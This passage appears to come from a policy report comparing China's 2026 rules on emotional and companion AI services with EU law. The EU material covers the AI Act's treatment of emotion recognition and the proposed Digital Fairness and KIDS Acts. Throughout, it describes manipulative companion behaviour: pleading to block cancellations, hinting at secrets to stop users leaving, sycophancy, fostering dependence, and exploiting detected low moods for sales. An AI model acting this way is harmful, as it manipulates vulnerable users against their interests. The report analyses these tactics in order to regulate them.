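|---|---|---|
| Excluded services | None | Customer service, knowledge questions, work, education and research tools, if they involve no sustained emotional interaction |
| Users' emotions | Providers must assess emotions and dependence | Providers must identify safety risks, and respond if they find extreme emotions or signs of dependence |
| Suicide risk | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
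| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Older users | No simulated relatives | Guidance and safety warnings |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Singer and Sheehan had expected the regulator to soften the rule on training data, because almost all Chinese AI companies train on users' conversations and existing standards only require them to offer an opt-out. They also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who objects to human takeovers because a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse.

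Some changes made the rules stricter. Providers must now ask all users for details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, whereas the draft required contacts only from minors and older people. The final text also adds a ban on catering excessively to users, so the rules now cover sycophancy.

### Does a daily voice assistant count?

Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes a 78-year-old retired teacher who has spoken to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it about the weather and what to wear, and thanks it for the answer. She asks her phone's assistant whether she can take her blood pressure medicine with cold medicine. To her, the AI is a companion that never loses patience when she repeats a question.

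The exclusion for knowledge services seems designed for questions like hers. But a service that answers questions can still fall under the Measures if it also provides sustained emotional interaction. The Measures do not define that phrase, and Chinese legal scholars have proposed different tests for it.

While the Measures were still a draft, Hong Yanqing, a member of the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, proposed three criteria for identifying emotional interaction. According to Singer and Sheehan, a dialogue would qualify if it met at least two: the system actively recognises emotion, the result affects its output, and it has a "structured empathetic style". An assistant that replies "you don't sound so sure" to a flat "great" probably meets the first two. Hong's test would therefore cover many expressive voice assistants, whatever their makers sell them for.

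*Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement* (Dong and Wang, 2026) proposes giving less weight to tone in a single exchange and more to whether a lasting emotional relationship forms. It suggests four signs: conversations that continue over time, responses based on the user's history, replies that go beyond the task to offer comfort or company, and a purpose other than getting something done. A service need not show all four. The paper also proposes rewriting the definition to cover products whose main function or feature is to build or maintain such a relationship.

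The teacher's speaker probably falls outside the Measures, since its answers stay practical and most of the companionship comes from her. It is much harder to say whether the Measures cover a general assistant that remembers her late husband, asks how she slept and lowers its voice when she sounds tired. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in Southern Metropolis Daily's *Changes in anthropomorphic interaction services* (2026), says that a tool breaks the rules if it quietly adds "emotional memory" and gradually becomes a companion. A technical standard could settle the question, but a standards official was still calling for supporting standards when the Measures took effect, according to Economic Information Daily's *New rules for anthropomorphic AI services take effect* (2026).

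A video assistant with an animated face may be subject to further rules. Han Kun's *Regulatory themes and compliance boundaries for anthropomorphic AI* (2026) notes that the Cyberspace Administration has also drafted measures on digital virtual humans. The Measures do not mention foreign companies, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) considers the Measures unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

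### Duties towards all users

Article 8 prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful rights and interests. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulative AI, it does not require the harm to be significant, so it could cover an assistant that pleads in a hurt voice until a user buys a $20 plan.

The same article deals with dependence, but its wording is less clear. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* interprets it as banning excessive catering to users that either induces dependence or damages their real relationships. In City-Yuwa's translation, a violation appears to require damage to relationships. On that reading, a regulator would need evidence that users had withdrawn from other people, which is hard to obtain. Article 10 avoids this difficulty by forbidding providers to make dependence, psychological control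 or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. A regulator could look for such goals in a company's training objectives and internal tests.

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. If a provider finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent, it must remind them prominently, for example in a pop-up, that AI generates the content. Most dependent users already know this, so the reminder may do little for them. Providers must also remind all users about their usage time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary links this reminder to signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules does not. The reminder can appear in a pop-up or in the conversation itself, where a voice assistant can speak it aloud.

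When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to hold them back. The draft mentioned buttons and keywords as ways to ask, and the final text adds voice commands. Hinting at a secret was the most effective tactic in the goodbye experiments, and doing so after a user has asked to leave would probably violate this rule. The Measures don't specify whether an ordinary "I'm off to bed" counts as a request to leave or the user has to give a recognised command.

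The crisis rules have two levels. If a provider finds that a user is in an extreme emotional state, the service must offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows an intention of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. US state laws generally require only a referral to a crisis service. Contacting a relative might save a user's life, but it could also expose them to a parent or spouse who is contributing to their distress.

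### Children, older people and conversation data

Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They need a parent's consent to offer any other anthropomorphic service to a child under 14. They must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode whose settings include time limits and reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

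For older users, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display warnings and respond promptly to requests for help. The final rules drop the draft's ban on simulated relatives, so a widow can talk to a copy of her husband's voice. Some people will find that comforting, but a familiar voice could also make a sales pitch much harder to resist.

Users can copy and delete their conversations. Providers need explicit consent to give the data to third parties, unless the law provides otherwise, and separate consent to train a model on conversations that contain sensitive personal information.

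### Assessments and penalties

A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches an emotional service or feature, makes a major technical change, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how well the service identifies people in crisis, how long people use it and how it handles complaints. Just Security notes that emotional dependence is not a separate category, although usage times may partly indicate it. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and can remove one that has not.

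Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn the provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that harm someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, but being ordered to close the service or having it removed from app stores could be very expensive.

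### Detecting distress without building a record of it

The final text no longer requires providers to assess every user's emotions, but several of its duties are hard to perform without doing so. Providers must identify risks to users promptly, be able to warn of excessive dependence, and report on how they recognise extreme states. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

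A label such as "suicidal" or "dependent" is among the most sensitive things a company can record about someone. Dong and Wang observe that information about mental state is usually both private and sensitive. A company needs separate consent to train a distress detector on the most useful conversations, and a person in crisis is in a poor position to give it. The duty to call an emergency contact is also hard to reconcile with the limit on sharing conversations. A provider could probably reduce that problem by telling the contact that the user may be in danger, without sending a transcript.

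The same label could serve the opposite purpose. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan warns that an AI that identifies users' emotional weaknesses can use those weaknesses to prolong the interaction. Xin considers it an open question how far platforms should intervene in users' lives to protect them.

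Dong and Wang want providers to learn more about users' mental health. They propose a risk assessment before someone starts a highly immersive service, based on questionnaires, behaviour and any medical evidence the user supplies, with further assessments as the person's condition changes. The service could then limit its more intense features for people at higher risk. They would bar companies from using the results for commercial profiling or pricing, and let users challenge a result and have a human review it. These safeguards are sensible, but people who only want someone to talk to after work would still have to disclose their mental state first.

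Providers can avoid some of the conflict by using signals that reveal less about the user. For the two-hour reminder, they only have to track time. They may also be able to spot dependence from long sessions every night, without analysing what the user said, although someone who talks for three hours may only be practising English.

A provider could detect a crisis from the user's words alone. The duty to contact someone applies when the user clearly shows an intention of self-harm, and an explicit statement is better evidence of that than a flat voice. The provider would then not have to analyze how users sound, but it would miss a person who says "I'm fine" in a despairing voice. A label marking someone as at risk of self-harm would also be no less sensitive for being based on words. A speech-to-speech assistant might also have to produce a transcript that it doesn't otherwise need.

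The detector could run on the user's phone and alert the company only when the signs were strong. The company would then hold far fewer emotional labels, but it would still receive the recordings if its main voice model ran on remote servers. A detector small enough for a phone may also make more mistakes, and the company would find them harder to study.

The provider could instead delete each inference as soon as it has acted on it. This works well when the inference only prompts a softer reply or a single question, but not for detecting dependence, which may only become apparent over months. The provider could keep a running score and discard the evidence, but users could not then easily dispute the score. Providers must also keep records when they restrict a service because of a major safety risk, and report on how they handle crises. The reports could give counts of alerts and outcomes,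 which would reveal much less than a file on each person.

Because even a good detector raises many false alarms, a provider could respond to weak signs by asking how the user is, and call a relative only after an explicit statement. It could keep a short record of the call, which the user could see and challenge. The Measures allow this approach but do not require it. Zhang says they set no numerical thresholds for dependence or human intervention, which leaves companies to choose their own.

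### Companies close their custom characters

China's largest chatbot apps responded by removing companions from their general assistants, which stayed online. These "agents" were chatbots with a fixed character, such as a tutor, a celebrity or a lover. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its agent feature on 30 June. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen announced it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent services on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao, where users could choose a character's voice or clone their own, also closed its feature on 15 July.

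Doubao attributed the closure to "product function adjustments" and did not mention the Measures, but the timing suggests they were a major reason. According to Zhang, users had created too many agents for the companies to check which had become companions, so the companies closed them all. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote an analyst who thought the companies also wanted to spend less on features that made little money. Ma and Zhang also report that Shanghai's internet regulator had announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents in June.

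Reports differ on what happened to Doubao's conversations after 15 October, which matters greatly to people who had confided in a character for years. Ma and Zhang report that the conversations were permanently deleted, but Chen reports that users could no longer see the data in the app and that the company would handle it under its privacy policy.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the Measures took effect, said only that the app "may" require age verification. Some smaller apps were stricter. *Drawing safety boundaries for "AI companionship"* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) reports that EVE and MoMood required adults to provide their name, identity number and an emergency contact, and that some platforms locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. These checks make it harder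 for children to pass as adults, but they also link users' legal identities to intimate conversations. Southern Metropolis Daily found that another app had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

Users who lose a companion on a large platform may therefore move to an app with weaker safeguards. Yao Rong, an education professor quoted by People's Daily Overseas Edition, argues that pop-ups and a minors' mode do not prove that a company has met its duty. Regulators should also look at whether the design encourages dependence and whether the company acts when it finds a risk.

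### Grief, and the case against restriction

For *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), Sixth Tone interviewed a 24-year-old student named Li, who had talked to a Doubao character for more than five hours a day. She said it had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt and that losing it felt like a breakup. Another woman had built a character from recordings of her former boyfriend's voice and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She described her use as an addiction that kept her attached to the past, but she grieved when the character disappeared and paid for a replacement on another platform. Just Security reports that some parents of heavy users were relieved.

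These accounts support both critics of companion apps and critics of restriction, because grief on this scale is a sign of emotional dependence and also a harm caused by the closure. Someone with few friends may spend more hours alone after losing a companion. Guangming Daily's *Beware of AI companionship becoming an emotional necessity* (2026) supports the Measures but acknowledges research in which users reported less loneliness, more support and a place to express feelings without judgement. A therapist quoted in the title of TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* makes a similar point.

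Supporters of the rules can answer that the Measures do not ban AI companions for adults. The Measures even encourage services for older people and people with special needs, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Supporters are also concerned about people who stop seeking human company. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people, according to Xinhua. The survey does not show that AI caused this preference, since children who are already lonely may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

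A few interviews also can't show whether the closures made people lonelier overall. To find out, researchers could follow former Doubao users and compare those who moved to another companion with those who stopped. The most attached users are probably the most likely to move, so researchers would need to account for that.

Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should let users save their memories and transfer their characters, and should give them some way to mourn. The Measures require only advance notice when a service closes, or a prompt announcement if advance notice is impossible. Doubao gave twelve days' notice, followed by three months in which users could export their conversations or move their characters to Maoxiang. The two apps do not share servers, and some users doubted that a transferred character would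 be the one they knew.

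## The EU's 2026 rules on classification and disclosure, and its proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU has no counterpart to China's rules on emotional AI services. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found no specific EU framework for AI companions, although the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) may apply to them. If an assistant counts as an emotion recognition system under the AI Act, the Act bans most uses of it in workplaces and schools and treats it as high-risk everywhere else.

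### The high-risk category and its postponement

Point 1(c) of Annex III to the AI Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use of AI. Providers must manage a system's risks for as long as it is in use, train it on suitable data, document how it works, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. They must also check that the system meets these requirements before they sell it, and register it in an EU database. Most providers of high-risk systems can do this check themselves, but for emotion recognition an outside body must do it unless the provider has followed recognised EU standards. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

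Some of these duties are relevant to the dispute over reading emotions. The training data must suit the people and setting the system is meant for, so a company would struggle to defend a detector trained only on actors' voices. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act does not specify which measure to use. A company could report how many distressed users its detector catches and omit how many of its alarms are false, unless the technical standards require both figures.

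Human oversight is harder to arrange because nobody at the company listens to private conversations as they happen, and few users would want anyone to. The provider might let users see and override the assistant's conclusions about them. It might instead have staff review a sample of alarms, but that would expose intimate conversations to strangers.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards were not ready. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Voice assistants may not stay exempt for long. OpenAI, for example, replaced its default voice mode less than two years after releasing it.

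### What the draft guidelines count as emotion recognition

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May. It can still change the wording before adopting a final version, and only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

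In the draft, the European Commission states that "language-based AI social companions" are not specifically classified as high-risk. It adds that a provider might in some cases intend a companion to infer emotions from biometric data, such as a user's voice or face in a call, and that the companion would then be high-risk. (The draft cites point 1(b), on biometric categorisation, apparently a slip for 1(c).)

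One of its examples is a call centre whose software analyses the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices, perhaps to transfer angry callers to a human agent. Such software is high-risk whether or not it identifies the caller. Budapest Bank's system for ranking dissatisfied customers would probably be classified as high-risk today.

Another example is a smartwatch that monitors moods such as sadness or boredom from the wearer's voice and heart rate, and suggests ways to feel better. The Commission regards inferring emotions as intrusive in itself, and considers the watch high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. This is a strict reading, because people who buy a watch to track their own moods have chosen the analysis, unlike a concert audience whose mood a security company monitors, another example on the Commission's list. But the wearer may still believe a wrong result.

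The Act's exclusions for physical states and obvious expressions still apply. The draft's examples are a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep and one that counts how often a television presenter smiles.

Under the draft, a provider also cannot avoid the category by saying that its system detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger. If a provider divides the work between modules, with one analysing the voice and another composing the reply, the Commission treats them as a single system when together they serve a high-risk purpose.

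### Three versions of one assistant

Suppose a company sells a companion assistant in three versions. A user comes home, sighs and says in a flat voice, "Yeah, the interview went great."

The transcript version turns the remark into text and passes only the words to its language model. The tone version is a speech-to-speech model that replies more softly because of how the user sounds, but produces no label. The mood-log version also labels the remark "low mood after interviews" and saves the label for later conversations.

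| | Transcript version | Tone version | Mood-log version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses biometric data, as the AI Act defines it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk under point 1(c) from December 2027? | No | Depends on its intended purpose | Yes |
| Notice of emotion recognition since August 2026? | No | Depends on its intended purpose | Yes |
| Notice that it is AI? | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious |

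The version that uses only a transcript is outside the category, even if it infers depression from the user's words, because a transcript contains no biometric data.

The version that keeps a mood log resembles the smartwatch. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but not those that profile people. Keeping a record of someone's moods to adapt to them is almost certainly profiling.

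The tone version is the difficult case. Its maker could argue that it only matches obvious features of the voice. A regulator could answer that the model has learned from data which voices should get a gentle response, and that this amounts to inferring emotion even if it never outputs the word "sad". The draft partly supports both arguments, because it excludes merely detecting a raised voice or a whisper but counts machine learning from data as a way to infer emotion.

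The company's description of the product could determine whether it is high-risk. Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it in its advertisements and other documents, includes a use listed in Annex III. If the company advertises the tone version as "a companion that hears how you feel", it has probably described an emotion recognition system, but it would have a good argument that it had not if it advertised the same model as "a more natural voice". Google's two descriptions of affective dialog differ in a similar way.

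A business customer can also change the model's purpose. If an insurer rents the tone version for its telephone line and instructs it to transfer callers who sound angry, the insurer has given a general voice model a high-risk purpose and takes on the duties of a provider under Article 25 of the Act. A small firm could do this with one sentence of written instructions and not realise it.

Relying on intended purpose lets a company work out its duties before it releases a product, and a voice model does not become high-risk merely because someone could use it to detect anger. But companies also gain by saying less about what their models do. The mood-log version carries the heaviest duties even though users can read and dispute its labels, while the tone version may respond to the same sadness without leaving a record.

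The category is also only a rough guide to which assistants are manipulative. The transcript version could answer every goodbye with "I'll be so lonely", and point 1(c) would not apply. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards" against manipulation and dependence. The Act's ban on manipulation does cover text, but only where significant harm is likely.

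### Telling people that they are talking to AI

The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, 16 months before providers of emotion recognition systems must meet the high-risk requirements.

Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission published its final *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* on 20 July. In its summary of the guidelines, the Commission says that people must be "explicitly informed", which suggests that a slightly robotic voice would not be enough. The notice must be clear and accessible, and come no later than the first interaction. A voice assistant could speak the notice, which would also help people who cannot see a screen. Article 50 does not require the periodic reminders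 that New York and China require.

Providers do not have to give the notice if, in context, the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Someone who taps the voice button in the ChatGPT app almost certainly knows that an AI will answer, but someone who phones a restaurant may not. The same voice model may therefore need a notice on the phone but not in the app.

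Other cases fall in between. A guest who hears a lively voice from a friend's kitchen speaker might mistake it for a phone call. A lifelike face on a video call is not plainly artificial in the way that a talking whale avatar is. Under the Act's recitals, providers that intend their products for children or people with disabilities should take those users' characteristics into account, so the maker of a talking toy cannot rely on what would be obvious to an adult.

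An avatar that looks or sounds like a real person may also be a deepfake, which the Act defines as generated or altered content that resembles real people, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. If it is, the deployer must disclose that the content is artificial. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to the audio and video their systems generate. These marks help software detect synthetic content, but a person listening to a call will not notice them.

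### Telling people that software is reading their emotions

Article 50(3) requires the deployer of an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. This notice may be more useful to regular users than a notice that an assistant is AI, because they cannot tell by listening whether it is analysing their voice for sadness. The experiments on AI notices did not test this kind, so nobody knows whether it would make people more cautious or make them hide how they feel.

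A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except a private individual using it for personal purposes. A call centre is clearly the deployer of software it uses on its customers. A company that develops an AI companion and runs it on its own servers is probably both provider and deployer, though it could argue that the companion is used by each customer rather than by the company. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have to tell the user about the emotion recognition, because private individuals are exempt.

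| Situation | Who must inform whom |
|---|---|
| A user opens a well-known AI app | Probably nobody, because the use of AI is obvious |
| An AI agent answers a restaurant's telephone | The agent's provider must build in a notice to callers |
| A call centre analyses customers' voices for anger | The call centre must tell its customers |
| A company runs the mood-log version on its servers | The company must probably tell users, and others whose voices it analyses |
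| A shop uses a lifelike avatar of a real actor | The provider must disclose the AI, and the shop must disclose the likeness |
| A watch analyses its wearer's mood without contacting the maker | Perhaps nobody, because the wearer is a private user |

The people exposed to an emotion recognition system can include a partner talking in the background, who would not see a pop-up on the account holder's phone. The company could have the assistant announce the analysis aloud.

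Companies can choose how to meet these duties, taking the guidelines into account. National market surveillance authorities enforce the duties, together with the Commission's AI Office for the systems it supervises. The maximum fine for breaching them is the same as for breaching the high-risk rules.

If the tone version is not an emotion recognition system, its maker again avoids the rules for such systems. The maker would have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, unless that was obvious, but not that the assistant changes its manner when a user sounds sad. Misleading people about this could still breach consumer law, which the Commission now wants to rewrite.

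### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which its *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) presents as a response to unfair commercial practices online. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal keeps the substance of the directive and adds nearly twenty obligations concerning digital products. Breaking any of them would automatically count as an unfair practice.

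Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already contains similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices that the directive or the GDPR covers. The new ban would apply to any business with an online interface, including the maker of a companion app.

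An annex lists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten, including fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the list because regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex case-by-case assessments.

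For the most widespread infringements across the EU, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would also need the power to impose fines, with a maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The Commission could fine a company with worldwide annual turnover of €1 billion up to €60 million, twelve times what Italy fined the maker of Replika.

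### Whether the proposal reaches an assistant's pleas

An authority would have a good case under Article 10 of the proposal against the companion app that responds to a cancellation by pleading in a trembling voice and offering a more expensive plan. The authority would not have to show significant harm, as it would under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, and could argue that the app manipulated the user even if the user did not believe that the assistant would be lonely.

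The company's best reply might be that Article 10 concerns interfaces, meaning screens, menus and buttons, and that the plea is part of a conversation. The defendants in *Garcia* made a similar distinction between a product and the words it produces. The argument is weaker for a voice assistant that users cancel by speaking, because the conversation is the interface and the assistant's reply determines how easy it is to leave.

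If the assistant accepted a second request to cancel, the ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision might not apply, and the authority would have to rely on the general prohibition. If the assistant kept pleading with the user not to cancel, the authority could use the list without having to measure how the pleas affected anyone. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), the proposal would also require companies to make subscriptions easier to cancel and let customers reach a human if a chatbot could not solve their problem.

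The proposal could also cover an assistant's plea to stay when no money is involved. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". The Commission had previously set out this view in non-binding guidance. An assistant that answers "I'm off to bed" by hinting at a secret is trying to influence such a decision. These hints annoyed people very little in the goodbye experiments, so an authority that waited for complaints might never investigate.

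In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a wimpy law"), Meineck (2026) calls Article 10 ambitious but says its value will depend on enforcement.

### When a user counts as vulnerable

The proposal also rewords the test for vulnerable consumers, replacing the current directive's "infirmity, age or credulity" with disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" (Article 5(3)).

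Sibony and colleagues welcome the new wording because it recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. It would cover a man whose wife died last week much better than "infirmity" does. It probably would not cover a woman who has had a bad day at work, and it is doubtful whether long-term loneliness would count without evidence that it had impaired the person's judgement.

Domínguez de Olazábal doubts that the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers makes sense online. Exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and companies can observe those states and adapt to them. Some members of the European Parliament agree. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* ("How the EU wants to protect consumers on the internet"), Ströbele Romero (2026) quotes the Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose as saying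 that most people can be cheated online and that everyone is at risk.

A fixed category of vulnerable people works especially poorly for emotionally responsive assistants, because an assistant could treat a user as an average customer in the morning and take advantage of their low mood that night. The general ban in Article 10 is more useful here than the reworded test because it does not require the user to belong to a vulnerable group.

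### Advertisements and prices based on mood

Article 12 of the proposal would stop companies from using special category data to target advertisements, and from using profiling to target advertisements at people they know to be minors. The mood-log version could not use the label "probably depressed" to choose an advertisement, because that label is health data. Article 12 would let it use "annoyed" or "low mood after interviews" with an adult, but the European Data Protection Board would still expect the company to get consent.

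According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment (the study that accompanies a proposal) included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it. Such a ban could have covered an advertisement timed to a user's sadness without anyone having to decide whether sadness is health data. Meineck would forbid all tracking and profiling for advertising, and points out that advertisers already sort people into groups such as those who see themselves as losers.

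Article 13 would bar a company from using profiling to set an individual price that is reasonably likely to harm someone it knows to be a minor or vulnerable. The company would have to know this "with reasonable certainty", but would not have to collect more data to find out. A company whose assistant had heard a user describe a bereavement could hardly claim ignorance, but one whose assistant had only detected a flat voice might, because emotion detection is unreliable.

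### An off switch for addictive features

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, report that the Digital Fairness Act and the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists these as automatic playback, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and "certain AI interactions". Cailian Press, a Chinese news agency that summarised other outlets' reports the day before publication, said a leaked draft covered AI systems that prolong use by simulating human relationships. Such a rule would probably apply to an assistant that says "I've waited all day for you".

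Article 17 would mainly require companies to let users switch these features off. It would not ban them for adults. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because of concerns about business models and consumers' experience.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argues that many adults like such features. Her example, Ströbele Romero reports, is apps that count how many days in a row someone has exercised or practised a language. "For adults, we want choice and transparency," Virkkunen said, according to The Brussels Times. A lonely adult who enjoys being greeted warmly could make the same case for a companion app, and the backlash to the closure of Doubao's characters shows how much losing that choice can hurt.

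Critics want an opt-in rather than an off switch. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, says an off switch leaves responsibility with users, whose choices the app is designed to undermine. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the proposal for the Greens, calls the approach a "historic mistake" and expects it to produce another version of the cookie banner, which people click away without reading. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This is weak evidence of public opinion because respondents chose to take part and the figure excludes those who opposed any action.

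An opt-in is easier to justify for AI companions than for exercise apps, because users who have grown dependent on an assistant are the least likely to switch off the behaviour that made them dependent. In one analysis of the MIT and OpenAI trial, emotional support from an AI was also better only when people had chosen it, as an opt-in would require.

Either rule would still need to define what the switch turns off. A company can disable automatic playback and everyone can see that it has stopped, but a model's warmth comes from its training and is spread through its words, timing and tone. The company could instruct the assistant not to claim to have feelings or ask users to stay in the conversation, which would be fairly easy to check. The trial's results for the neutral voice suggest that heavy users might be no better off if the company only made the voice flat.

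Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a company accused of manipulation could cite its off switch as a defence. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that Article 10 applies even when users can turn a feature off.

In the consultation before the proposal, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing rules already address these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Their argument is reasonable for pleas at cancellation, which an authority could already challenge as undue influence. It is less convincing for a companion that keeps people talking through pleasant conversation, because none of the existing rules was written for that.

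The Commission estimates that the proposed measures would prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. The Parliament and national governments have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so they are unlikely to affect any assistant before 2028.

### Children and the proposed KIDS Act

The Commission proposed stricter rules for children on 17 September 2026. Virkkunen said chatbots and assistants would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* ("The EU Kids Act targets overly friendly AI chatbots").

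Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 of the KIDS Act applies to AI companions and to general conversational chatbots that minors can access. A general assistant would therefore have the same duties as a companion app, so most of the disputes over scope that complicate the US state laws would matter less. Article 14 would also cover all three versions of the imaginary assistant, because it would apply whether or not the assistant used biometric data.

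Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. A social network or game with a chatbot could not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

Roeingh's main criticism is that nobody has drawn the line between attachment and dependence. Suppose a companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. It may do harm only through weeks of such messages. Providers would have to predict that harm before release, with very little research to guide them. The MIT and OpenAI trial, for example, included no children. A company could test whether its assistant claims to miss people or discourages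 them from leaving, but those tests would not show whether a child would become dependent on a patient, honest and agreeable voice.

Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, even though training can make them agreeable. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the duty covers the system's behaviour however the model acquired it. If training on users' ratings led a model to plead, the provider would have to correct that behaviour.

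By default, an assistant could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, or analysis based on them, unless safety required it. The mood-log version could not greet a 15-year-old with a question about last week's low mood. It could take account of a suicidal remark from the previous evening, and it could presumably warn a child about a peanut allergy, which New York's law may prevent. For these safety uses, providers would have to store some of the most sensitive things children tell the assistant and make sure that it did not otherwise use them.

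The KIDS Act would also ban addictive features for children, while adults would only be able to switch them off. European Digital Rights objects to relying on age in this way. Ströbele Romero reports Domínguez de Olazábal's view that practices harmful to everyone should be illegal for everyone, and that rules for minors alone lead to age checks in more places. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems exclude software that estimates age from a face or typing style from the high-risk category for biometric categorisation, because age is not a sensitive characteristic under the GDPR. By the same reasoning, a company could estimate a user's age from their voice without taking on the duties for high-risk systems, but software that inferred sadness from the same recording would be high-risk.
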